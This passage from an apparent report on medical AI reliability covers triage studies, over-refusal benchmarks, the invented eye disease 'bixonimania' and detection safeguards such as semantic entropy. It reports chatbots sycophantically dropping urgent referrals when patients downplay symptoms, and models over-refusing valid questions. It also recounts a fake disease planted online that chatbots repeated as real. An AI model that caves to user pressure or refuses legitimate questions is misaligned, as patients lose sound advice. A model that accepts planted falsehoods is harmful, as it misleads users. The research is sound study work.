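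In these cases, both GPT-4 and the doctors tended to overestimate the probability of unlikely diagnoses. This is some evidence against the idea that a model will treat every unlikely disease as impossible. But the cases were about common tests for familiar conditions, which appear often in training text. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and even the better forecaster was not well calibrated, since it estimated 26% for something with a probability below 1%. Before relying on a current model's probabilities, a hospital would need to measure them again and include diseases with a true probability of one in a thousand or less.

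### When patients play down their symptoms

Models can also dismiss a true and serious possibility because the patient wants them to. Epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026) describes a study on obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Ratneswaran and colleagues presented the study in September 2026 at the European Respiratory Society's congress in Barcelona. The disease is common, so the study did not test rare claims, but it measured false reassurance more directly than the diagnostic benchmarks do.

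The researchers wrote seven fictional cases that all met the guideline criteria for referral to a sleep study. They ran each case as a scripted conversation with five free chatbots, in two versions with identical medical facts. The patient cooperated in one version, but minimised the symptoms and resisted referral in the other. This made 700 conversations, or ten for each combination of case, version and chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly.

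The chatbots recommended specialist assessment in all 350 conversations with the cooperative patient. With the reluctant patient, they maintained this advice in 64.3% of conversations and dropped it in the other 125. The best chatbot maintained it in 85.7% of its conversations and the worst in 55.7%. The other three must have averaged about 60%, so the best chatbot was an exception.

The chatbots did worst in the most dangerous cases. Respiratory Therapy reports that they kept to the right advice in only 22% of conversations about a textbook severe case and 32% of conversations about patients who fell asleep while driving. When they dropped the referral in cases with a driving risk, they usually didn't mention the danger of driving. In up to half of the conversations with reluctant patients, they offered lifestyle tips instead of the sleep study.

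The chatbots scored perfectly with cooperative patients, so ignorance does not explain their errors. They were complying with the user, like the models that wrote letters about Tylenol although they could identify it as acetaminophen. Sycophancy led those models to accept a false claim, and here it led the chatbots to reject a true one because the user doubted it. Making a model more sceptical of what users tell it might therefore reduce both errors in some conversations, but it would harm a patient whose strange story is true.

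According to Epocrates, the chatbots sometimes underestimated the risk but never overestimated it. But all seven patients needed a referral, so the chatbots had almost no opportunity to be too cautious, and one that referred everyone who snored would have scored 100%.

*SIM-UT* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated emergencies. It covers about 5,000 turns of conversation with triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The tested systems included ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model with extra medical training. They typically chose the right level of urgency at first, then recommended less urgent care when users played down their symptoms, even though the users had added no new medical information. This happened with bleeding in pregnancy, a baby moving less in the womb and suspected meningitis in a child.

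Family and friends, like patients, can influence a model's triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 conditions. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation shifted were 11.7 times as high when family or friends minimised the symptoms, and most shifts were toward less urgent care. If a recommendation would otherwise shift 5% of the time, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 38%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

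### Refusing and declining to answer

A model can also fail someone by refusing to answer a valid question, which researchers call over-refusal or exaggerated safety. A typical cause is that a harmless question resembles a dangerous one. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol would harm a toddler because the child has just got hold of the bottle. Fine-tuning can make over-refusal worse, and may have done so in the tests with drug names, where the retrained models refused some requests based on genuine recalls.

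*CLINIC* tests 13 models in 15 languages on 18 tasks, including exaggerated safety and "honesty". In the honesty task, researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions designed to cause hallucinations, told it not to answer if it was unsure, and counted how often it abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 94.7%, while three models with special medical training scored between 40% and 42%. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 90.7% in those languages but 24.5% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

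The honesty score should be interpreted together with the over-refusal test, because a model that replied "unsure" to everything would get a perfect honesty score. The medical models' low scores are more informative, and they are consistent with Meditron3's results on invented drugs.

Rayeed and colleagues examined abstention on true but little-known facts in more detail. They wrote a harder set of 406 questions about contraindications, in which the wrong options were closely related diseases and a sixth option was "not enough information to tell". Every question had a right answer among the options.

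| Model | Right | Wrong | "Not enough information" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

OLMo has the highest accuracy of the four models and Granite the lowest. But OLMo gave nearly two wrong answers for every right one, while Qwen2.5 7B gave slightly fewer wrong answers than right ones. "I can't tell whether this drug is safe for you" would disappoint the woman with myasthenia gravis, but it might lead her to ask a pharmacist, whereas a confident wrong answer might not. The two models that often abstained did so far less on questions about what a drug treats (22.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 12.7% for Granite), so their abstentions depended partly on which facts they lacked.

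### Both errors in the same model

A few studies measure both false acceptance and false rejection in the same model, including Mo and colleagues' drug-name tests and Zhu and colleagues' cancer questions. Both found trade-offs. Meditron3 rejected fewer real drugs than Qwen2.5 but accepted many more invented ones. The cautious prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro correct more false premises but also wrongly challenge more sound questions. But models can also differ in how well they tell true claims from false ones. Qwen2.5 made both errors less often than OLMo on the drug names, so its advantage did not come from accepting or rejecting more names overall.

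Neither test compares impossible claims with rare but true ones. Most of the real drugs were not especially rare, and the sound cancer questions did not have to contain anything improbable. Models could wrongly reject rare but true claims, such as that a tick bite can cause a meat allergy, more often than they rejected the true claims in these tests.

Triage studies also measure two opposite errors, although they grade advice about urgency, not the truth of a claim. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly. But it recommended that patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the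 blood, or with lungs about to fail, see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

ChatGPT Health missed emergencies more than half the time, and it sent people with minor problems to a doctor more than half the time, because its advice tended toward the middle rather than being too relaxed throughout. An instruction to be more cautious might catch more emergencies, but would probably also send more people with minor illnesses to crowded emergency departments, where they could delay care for others. How to weigh the two errors is partly a matter of judgement. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, which uses 112 psychiatric cases, treats missed emergencies as its main outcome and over-triage as a secondary one.

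*CARE-Bench* allows for a response that can reduce both errors. When a patient's message leaves out information that would decide the level of care, the expected reply asks for it and adds any brief safety precautions. The same approach would suit the woman on ciprofloxacin. If a model asked when her weakness began and whether she had any muscle disease, her answers would be more informative than the rarity of her complaint.

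## What has been seen in live use

Evidence from outside laboratories consists mostly of a few errors that somebody happened to notice. In the best-known case, a researcher posted a false claim on the open internet as an experiment, and commercial chatbots and a medical journal repeated it.

### How an invented eye disease spread

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, was teaching students where language models get their information. She told Scientific American that she wanted an example they could trace from a few mentions online to a chatbot's answer. So her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. The name was a clue that the condition was fake, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

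In March 2024 the team began posting about the disease on the blogging site Medium. It then put two papers, one on 26 April and one on 6 May, on a preprint server, where researchers post work that other scientists have not yet reviewed.

Chatbots treated bixonimania as real almost at once. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. The second paper did not exist yet, and developers usually take months to train and release a model, so at least some of the chatbots had probably found the posts through a web search. If so, removing the fake papers from the training text would not have prevented those answers.

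Some users asked about bixonimania by name, while others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out the common causes and mentioned her screen time. That order is sensible for a diagnosis and would have been appropriate for a real rare disease, so the error lay in trusting the source for bixonimania.

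### Impossible claims inside the fake paper

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), contains some claims that are strictly impossible, whereas the claim that someone has bixonimania is merely false. The paper describes a trial by invented researchers led by Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

| Claim in the paper | Problem | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres | That range runs from green to red | Contradiction of a definition |
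| The trial had 50 participants, and also 50 in each of two groups | Both cannot be true | Contradiction of the record |
| Some participants had Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z | The real scale runs from I to VI | Invented entity |
| The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation helped to fund the trial | Sideshow Bob is a cartoon character | Invented entity |
| Light darkened the skin around the eyes | None that is obvious, since visible light can darken some people's skin | Possible |

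Spotting the fake required no medical training, because the paper calls its participants "made-up" three times. But its reference list would have misled a program that only looked for other sources, because it includes three earlier papers with "bixonimania" in their titles, two dated 2023, the year before the word first appeared online.

The wavelengths and participant numbers were a better reason for doubt than the unfamiliar name, because they would be wrong no matter how many papers supported them. The chatbots may have missed these clues because the search tool gave them only an extract, or they may have had the whole paper and never checked it.

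### From chatbots to a medical journal

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure".

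The sentence suited their results because a disease caused by screens would explain why patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones 6.6 hours. None of the measurements depended on the disease being real, but a reader had no reason to doubt that it existed. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat bixonimania as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now supported it. This is plausible, though she did not describe any measurements from before and after the citation.

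The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. It does not mention AI. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI tools and don't read what they cite, but people copied unread references long before chatbots existed.

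*Nature* published a full account on 7 April 2026 in Chris Stokel-Walker's article "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second paper, which had been online for 23 months. The page, now titled *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature*'s article, but there seems to be no published comparison of which ones improved. A correct answer about bixonimania is now weak evidence of better judgement because a model can find the news reports, as with serum neurostatin. A fairer test would use a newly invented disease, but that would put another false claim online.

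Nobody has reported that the experiment harmed a patient, and the team consulted doctors and patients to keep the risk low. Others might be less careful. The fake paper recommends research on blue-light filters and "specialized eyewear", and a company that sold such glasses could use the same method to invent a need for them, presumably without obvious signs of a hoax such as the paper's cartoon characters.

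### A brain structure that does not exist

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of research models for medicine. In one published example, the model read a CT scan of a patient's head and reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that died because its blood supply failed). The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia. Google chose the example to showcase the model because the radiologist's original report had missed the infarct.

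The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the correction, and employees told Moore that the original word was a typing error. After he complained publicly, Google restored "basilar" and added an explanation. The research paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication, but it still contained the error when The Verge's article appeared in August 2025.

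In the revised caption in Corrado and Barral (2024), *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Google calls "basilar" a "common mis-transcription" that the model learned from its training data and says the meaning is unchanged. A company spokesperson also pointed out that the model had found something the radiologist missed.

Doctors and other specialists disagreed about how much the error mattered. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at Providence, a group of 51 US hospitals, told The Verge, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typing error, but wanted to know what its consequences would be. Jonathan Chen of Stanford was less sure whether it was a hallucination or a typing error, and worried more about how trustworthy such a report sounds.

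Google's explanation is believable, since many radiologists dictate their reports and "basal" and "basilar" sound alike. Most doctors would probably guess which structure the model meant, and because the infarct was old, a misreading would be unlikely to lead to emergency treatment. But the explanation is not very reassuring, because a model that learns one transcription error from its training data can learn others, and some will change the meaning.

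The same paper reports more worrying errors than the wrong word. A radiologist compared 92 of the model's head-scan reports with the originals and judged that 53% would have led to the right care. In the most seriously flawed reports, about half the errors were missed findings and about half were invented ones, such as cysts or bleeding around the brain. Some patients do have cysts, so neither a medical dictionary nor a check for contradictions within the report would catch an invented one, and someone would have to look at the scan again.

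Shah also described an error closer to a strict impossibility. A pathology result was positive for cancer, but somebody had written "negative" in a note, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the mistake. A system that compared the note with the original result could have flagged the conflict.

A doctor may not notice that a model contradicts itself, because someone who asks only once sees only one answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, showed Google's later MedGemma model the same X-ray twice. It identified a rib problem when her question included the patient's age and gender, but described a normal chest when she left them out.

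Google did not offer Med-Gemini as a commercial product, and the basilar ganglia error appeared in a publication rather than a patient's care. The error is useful as evidence mainly because nobody had planted it. The many authors and reviewers who missed it had much less time pressure than a doctor in a busy clinic, though few of them may have been checking that line.

### The 2026 hazard list

ECRI, an independent US organisation that investigates patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. ECRI warns in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted inferior medical supplies and "even invented body parts". Wicklund (2026) reported the ranking in January.

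The most detailed example concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electric current. The current leaves the patient's body through a large pad called a return electrode. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly said it could. Bone close to the skin can prevent good contact, so the current may concentrate in a small area and burn the patient. The advice was a dangerous but ordinary false statement about where a real device can go, not an impossible or invented claim.

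ECRI mentions invented body parts in its warning but gives no number or example. This may refer to the basilar ganglia, in which case the warning and The Verge's article are evidence of only one incident.

The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, explains in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent it considers them, not necessarily by how often they cause incidents or how severe those are. Chatbots' first place therefore does not mean that they cause the most harm. ECRI's experts draw on safety reports and product evaluations. ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, not tools made for health such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, so its warning is of little help to a hospital considering a specialised product.

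ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* is fairly measured, describing wrong answers as happening "on occasion". ECRI's press release goes too far in stating that chatbots are programmed to always provide an answer, since some models decline quite often. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, declined to answer half of the hard questions about contraindications.

### What studies of working tools counted

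Larger studies of AI tools could in principle show how common these errors are, because researchers know how many visits, notes or conversations they examined. The largest involves AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work during visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians were randomly assigned to the two groups, according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*. The tool ran on GPT-4o and used green, yellow and red alerts.

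OpenAI reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so for every 100 diagnostic errors without the tool there were about 84 with it. OpenAI funded the study and several of its staff co-wrote it, but independent physicians rated the errors. iAfrica adds that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

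The physicians rated the clinicians' history-taking, investigations, diagnoses and treatments. None of these categories separates impossible or invented content from other errors. If the tool had recommended a drug that doesn't exist and the clinician had prescribed it, the physicians would presumably have recorded a treatment error.

The later safety review by Agweyu and colleagues comes closer, because it examined what the model wrote and counted contradictions with the clinician's note. It found eight, about 0.5% of the responses, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.1%.

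Audits of AI note-taking tools, which turn a recorded consultation into a medical note, do count invented content. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences that a language model had written from transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of those as major. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a note of 30 sentences would be

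$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the share of affected notes may be lower. The clinicians classed 43% of the hallucinations as fabrications and 30% as negations. A negation contradicts the transcript, as when a patient mentions chest pain and the note records none, so this audit did measure something close to an impossible claim. A fabrication, though, is usually a real symptom or plan that nobody mentioned, not a disease that doesn't exist. The notes came from experiments with different prompts, not from a clinic's everyday records.

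Everyday medical notes can be harder to check than notes made in experiments, because the original recordings may be gone. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company whose note-taking tool used Whisper, deleted the recordings for data safety. If a note contains a phrase like "hyperactivated antibiotics", which Whisper has produced, a later reader can tell that no such drug exists but may never find out what the doctor said.

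In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK fictional medical situations and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who chose their own source. Communication was part of the problem. For example, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

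| Study | Material | What it counted | Impossible or invented content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korom and colleagues | Real visits | Clinicians' errors | No separate category |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real visits | Faults in the model's responses | Contradictions with the note |
| Asgari and colleagues | Experimental notes | Hallucinations and omissions | Fabrications and negations |
| Bean and colleagues | Fictional situations | Whether people chose a relevant condition and the right level of care | No separate category |

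### Why the frequency is still unknown

The bixonimania and basilar ganglia cases show that these errors happen outside planned tests of chatbots' answers, and bixonimania also shows that such an error can spread to a journal. Neither case shows how common the errors are. ECRI cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million of them read about an invented disease, there would be about 40 cases a day, and if one in a thousand did, there would be about 40,000. A handful of published cases is compatible with either rate, because nearly all others would go unnoticed.

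Harm is even harder to measure, because researchers would have to follow people after their conversations with a chatbot and estimate what they would have done without it. Someone who believed in bixonimania might have just bought a pair of glasses, or might have put off seeing a doctor about a real eye disease.

Published cases overrepresent false acceptances because they are much easier to report than false rejections. A journalist can check in minutes that the brain has no basilar ganglia, but when a chatbot wrongly dismisses porphyria as too rare, its answer contains no obvious absurdity to report.

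## Safeguards and tests before clinical use

Nobody knows how often these errors occur in live use, so a hospital that wants to use a language model has to measure them before patients depend on its answers or catch them as they happen. Developers can try to prevent the errors with cautionary prompts or fine-tuning, or use modal difference vectors to look for signs of them in the model's activations. Hospitals usually can't retrain a model or see its activations, so they rely more on checking its inputs and answers.

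### Range and consistency checks

The simplest checks don't use a language model. A range check compares a number with fixed limits and would reject a core temperature of 70 °C. A consistency check compares two entries in a record and might flag a scan report on an organ that surgeons had already removed.

Such rules can separate impossible claims from improbable ones if their limits come from biology and definitions rather than from what is common. These limits are difficult to choose. A lower limit of 20 °C for core temperature would catch many faulty readings, but it would also have rejected Anna Bågenholm's 13.7 °C. A change in a patient's blood group usually means that someone has confused two patients, but a bone-marrow transplant can also cause it.

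A rule also needs data that a program can compare. If the only mention of a patient's spleen removal is in a scanned letter, a rule about missing organs will never apply to that patient. A language model could read the letter and record the operation in a form the rule can use, but then the rule would fail whenever the model misread the letter.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews consistency checks, which clinical laboratories use heavily. A delta check compares a patient's new result with the previous one, because a large jump may mean the tube contains someone else's blood. It may also mean the patient has become ill, so the check only flags unusual results. Newer programs check several results together, because when fluid from a drip has contaminated a sample, each result may be within its normal limits while the combination is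 odd. GPT-4 did worse than trained staff at recognising simulated contamination of this kind.

Even a very accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 tubes contain the wrong patient's blood, and that a program catches 45 of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. It classifies about 99% of the tubes correctly but raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study in which Graham and colleagues simulated a setting with few mix-ups. Between 1% and 67% of the alarms from one version of the program would have been right, depending on the threshold. Impossible claims are presumably rare in patients' charts too, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

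### Looking up names

To catch invented entities, a program can extract every disease, drug and test that a text mentions and search for each in a terminology, a maintained list of medical terms and their synonyms. For example, RxNorm covers drugs on the US market, and SNOMED CT covers diseases, findings and procedures. A search for "dimicillin" or "basilar ganglia" should find no match.

Looking up names in a list can't separate impossible claims from improbable ones. "An adrenal tumour is the cause of her primary hypertension" passes because both conditions are real, even though primary hypertension by definition has no identifiable cause. A newly described disease fails until somebody adds it to the list, although it may be what the patient has. The more complete the list, the more a missing name should worry a doctor. A missing name is strong evidence that a supposedly common US drug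 doesn't exist, but weak evidence against a syndrome first described last month.

Retrieval is a more flexible kind of lookup, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model. The urology system that refused to describe "Aadhises" gave better answers than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases, according to Heydari and Alavi. With retrieval, the small Llama 3 8B also did better than Llama 3.3 70B did without it. The researchers used only 150 questions, but the result is a good reason to try retrieval before paying for a larger model.

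*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval partly because a system can more safely refuse to answer when it finds no evidence. That works if the documents are reliable and fairly complete. A search of the open web in 2024 would have found evidence for bixonimania, while a search of a few textbooks might find none for a real but very rare disease.

Retrieval can also cause errors. Heydari and Alavi report that MMed-RAG's developers reduced the rate at which their medical-image retrieval system over-relied on retrieved text from 43.31% to 8.38%. The original rate suggests that a model with simple retrieval may often rely on passages when it should not.

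Finally, Heydari and Alavi note that *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. If a model accepts a report of a normal spleen in a patient whose spleen was removed, retrieving a medical paper won't help unless the system also retrieves the operation note.

### Token probability and stated confidence

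A model's uncertainty might also reveal a bad answer. A user can ask the model how confident it is, or a program can read the probability the model gave to the token it chose. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac et al., 2025) compared these two measures in nine models, none newer than 2024, on 2,522 MedQA questions. Each model had to give the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter.

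The models almost always stated high confidence, with typical values from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. This table shows how often each measure scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; chance would be 50%. The last two columns show how often the model was right when its token probability was above or below a cut-off.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
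| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 87% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 84% | 96% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 73% | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 51% | 71% | 82% | 45% |

Token probability was clearly the better measure for all nine models. The researchers seem to have chosen each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, so the last two columns may be somewhat too favourable.

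GPT-4o answered 89% of the 2,522 questions correctly. If a hospital had sent every answer below the cut-off to a doctor, the doctor would have received about 710 answers, roughly 470 of them correct. About 36 wrong answers above the cut-off would have reached the user unchecked.

Stated confidence has probably improved since then, as GPT-5.5's results on MetaMedQA suggest. Token probabilities also have practical limits. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because the models' developers did not make these probabilities available at the time. Token probabilities are also easy to interpret for a single-letter answer but not for a free-text reply. There are hundreds of ways to say that a patient needs a blood test, so any one wording can have a low probability even when the model's confidence is high.

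Neither measure separates impossible claims from improbable ones. A model can answer a question with an impossible premise with high confidence, yet have low confidence in an obscure truth, such as the danger of ciprofloxacin in myasthenia gravis. A filter that removed low-confidence answers would remove the warning about ciprofloxacin and keep the answer based on the impossible premise.

### Agreement between repeated answers

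Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure of uncertainty that works on free text. It is high when a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, and calculating it takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
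3. The program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, known as discrete semantic entropy, $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group *i*, and the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the wrong target for the cancer drug sotorasib, answering KRAS G12D instead of the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C. The table shows the entropy for some invented sets of 15 answers.

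| Answers | Entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 15 say G12C | 0 |
| 15 say G12D | 0 |
| 9 say G12C and 6 say G12D | 0.29 |
| 5 say G12C, 5 say G12D and 5 say G12V | 0.48 |
| All 15 are different | 1.18 |

For the set with nine and six answers, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the calculation is

$$-(0.6 \log_{10} 0.6 + 0.4 \log_{10} 0.4) \approx 0.13 + 0.16 = 0.29$$

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning. Most of these tasks were not medical and the models are now old, but two later studies tested the method on medical material.

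In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o answer more than 1,600 questions ten times each. The questions came from a UK exam for specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology and had never been public. Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones 76% of the time, compared with 62% for a measure based on token probabilities.

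Specialists then checked the answers to 105 of the questions. When all ten answers to a question fell into one group, the answers were right 90.48% of the time. That percentage matches 19 right out of 21, so the estimate is rough. The grouping was fully correct for only 30% of the questions, but the measure was still informative when the grouping contained errors.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used the measure as a filter in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. They put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, asking each question 15 times, and discarded those whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. According to the paper, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8% on the 499 that remained, but the paper's results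 for the two sets of images imply that the 63.8% should be 68.3%.

For GPT-4o, the filter removed about 260 wrong answers and about 110 right ones, and left about 80 wrong ones. So many remain partly because the limit of 0.3 is less strict than it looks. As the table of invented answers shows, a model that gives one answer nine times and a different one six times has an entropy of 0.29, so its answer passes.

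The filter also helped least with questions about abnormalities, which matter most to patients. It removed only 11 of GPT-4o's 125 questions about the type of scan, but 114 of the 125 about abnormalities in the image. It kept 31 of GPT-4.1's questions about abnormalities, and the model answered only three of those correctly, slightly worse than its accuracy without the filter.

### Why agreement does not prove truth

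In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, all 15 of GPT-4o's answers described an image as an MRI scan taken without contrast, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. The answers were wrong, but their entropy was zero, the lowest possible value, because they all agreed.

The 15 answers came from one model given one image, so whatever caused an error in the first answer could cause the same error in all of them. Repeating a question reveals only the mistakes that vary by chance. Agreement between 15 radiologists who had each examined the image separately would be much better evidence, because their mistakes would be less likely to coincide.

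Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. For one test, they chose a version without deliberately unanswerable questions, because in practice such questions don't produce the arbitrary errors the method detects. This is a concern for medicine, because an impossible premise is also likely to mislead a model in the same way each time, as many of Omar and colleagues' invented details seem to have done.

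*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It could help doctors decide which answers to check first. But a hospital that automatically trusted every low-entropy answer would accept the model's most consistent mistakes, and discarding every high-entropy answer could lose true but obscure diagnoses.

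The checks fail on different claims, so a hospital could combine them. This table shows what each would probably do with three claims.

| Claim | Consistency rule | Terminology lookup | Confidence or agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The spleen is normal, after its removal | Flags it if the program can read the operation | Passes it | Passes it if the model overlooks the operation every time |
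| The patient has bixonimania | Passes it | Flags it if the list is sound | Passes it if the model consistently accepts the name |
| A tick bite caused the meat allergy | Passes it | Passes it | May flag it if the model knows little about the allergy |

Of these checks, only the consistency rule can catch the spleen claim without depending on the model's judgement. Somebody has to write a rule for each kind of conflict and keep the data in order.

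### What the US regulator requires

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its guidance of 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software for clinicians does not count as a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
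3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

If software meets all four conditions, developers can sell it without FDA review as a device. The fourth condition depends on doctors noticing the software's errors, which they often failed to do in trials with deliberately wrong advice. Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

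Software that gives only one recommendation would normally fail the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements. One of its examples is a program that suggests a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The example gives no figure for "highly improbable", and whether medical language models can judge this is in doubt. A model that wrongly dismisses porphyria could suggest only gallstones, and its developer might believe the exception applies.

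The guidance comes closest to a check for impossible claims where it recommends that software display a warning to the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A pulse in an amputated foot would count as unexpected. But this advice is non-binding and concerns the software's output. It does not require developers to measure how often their software misses such a conflict.

According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA may also choose not to enforce its rules for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, if a professional reviews the summary. Such a summary could contain an error like "basilar ganglia", which the reviewer would have to spot.

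Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device, so the four conditions don't exempt it, though other FDA policies spare some low-risk software from enforcement. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in a regulated way, even though consumer tools are spreading. So the chatbots people consult about their symptoms have not passed FDA review for that use.

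### What the FDA may require later

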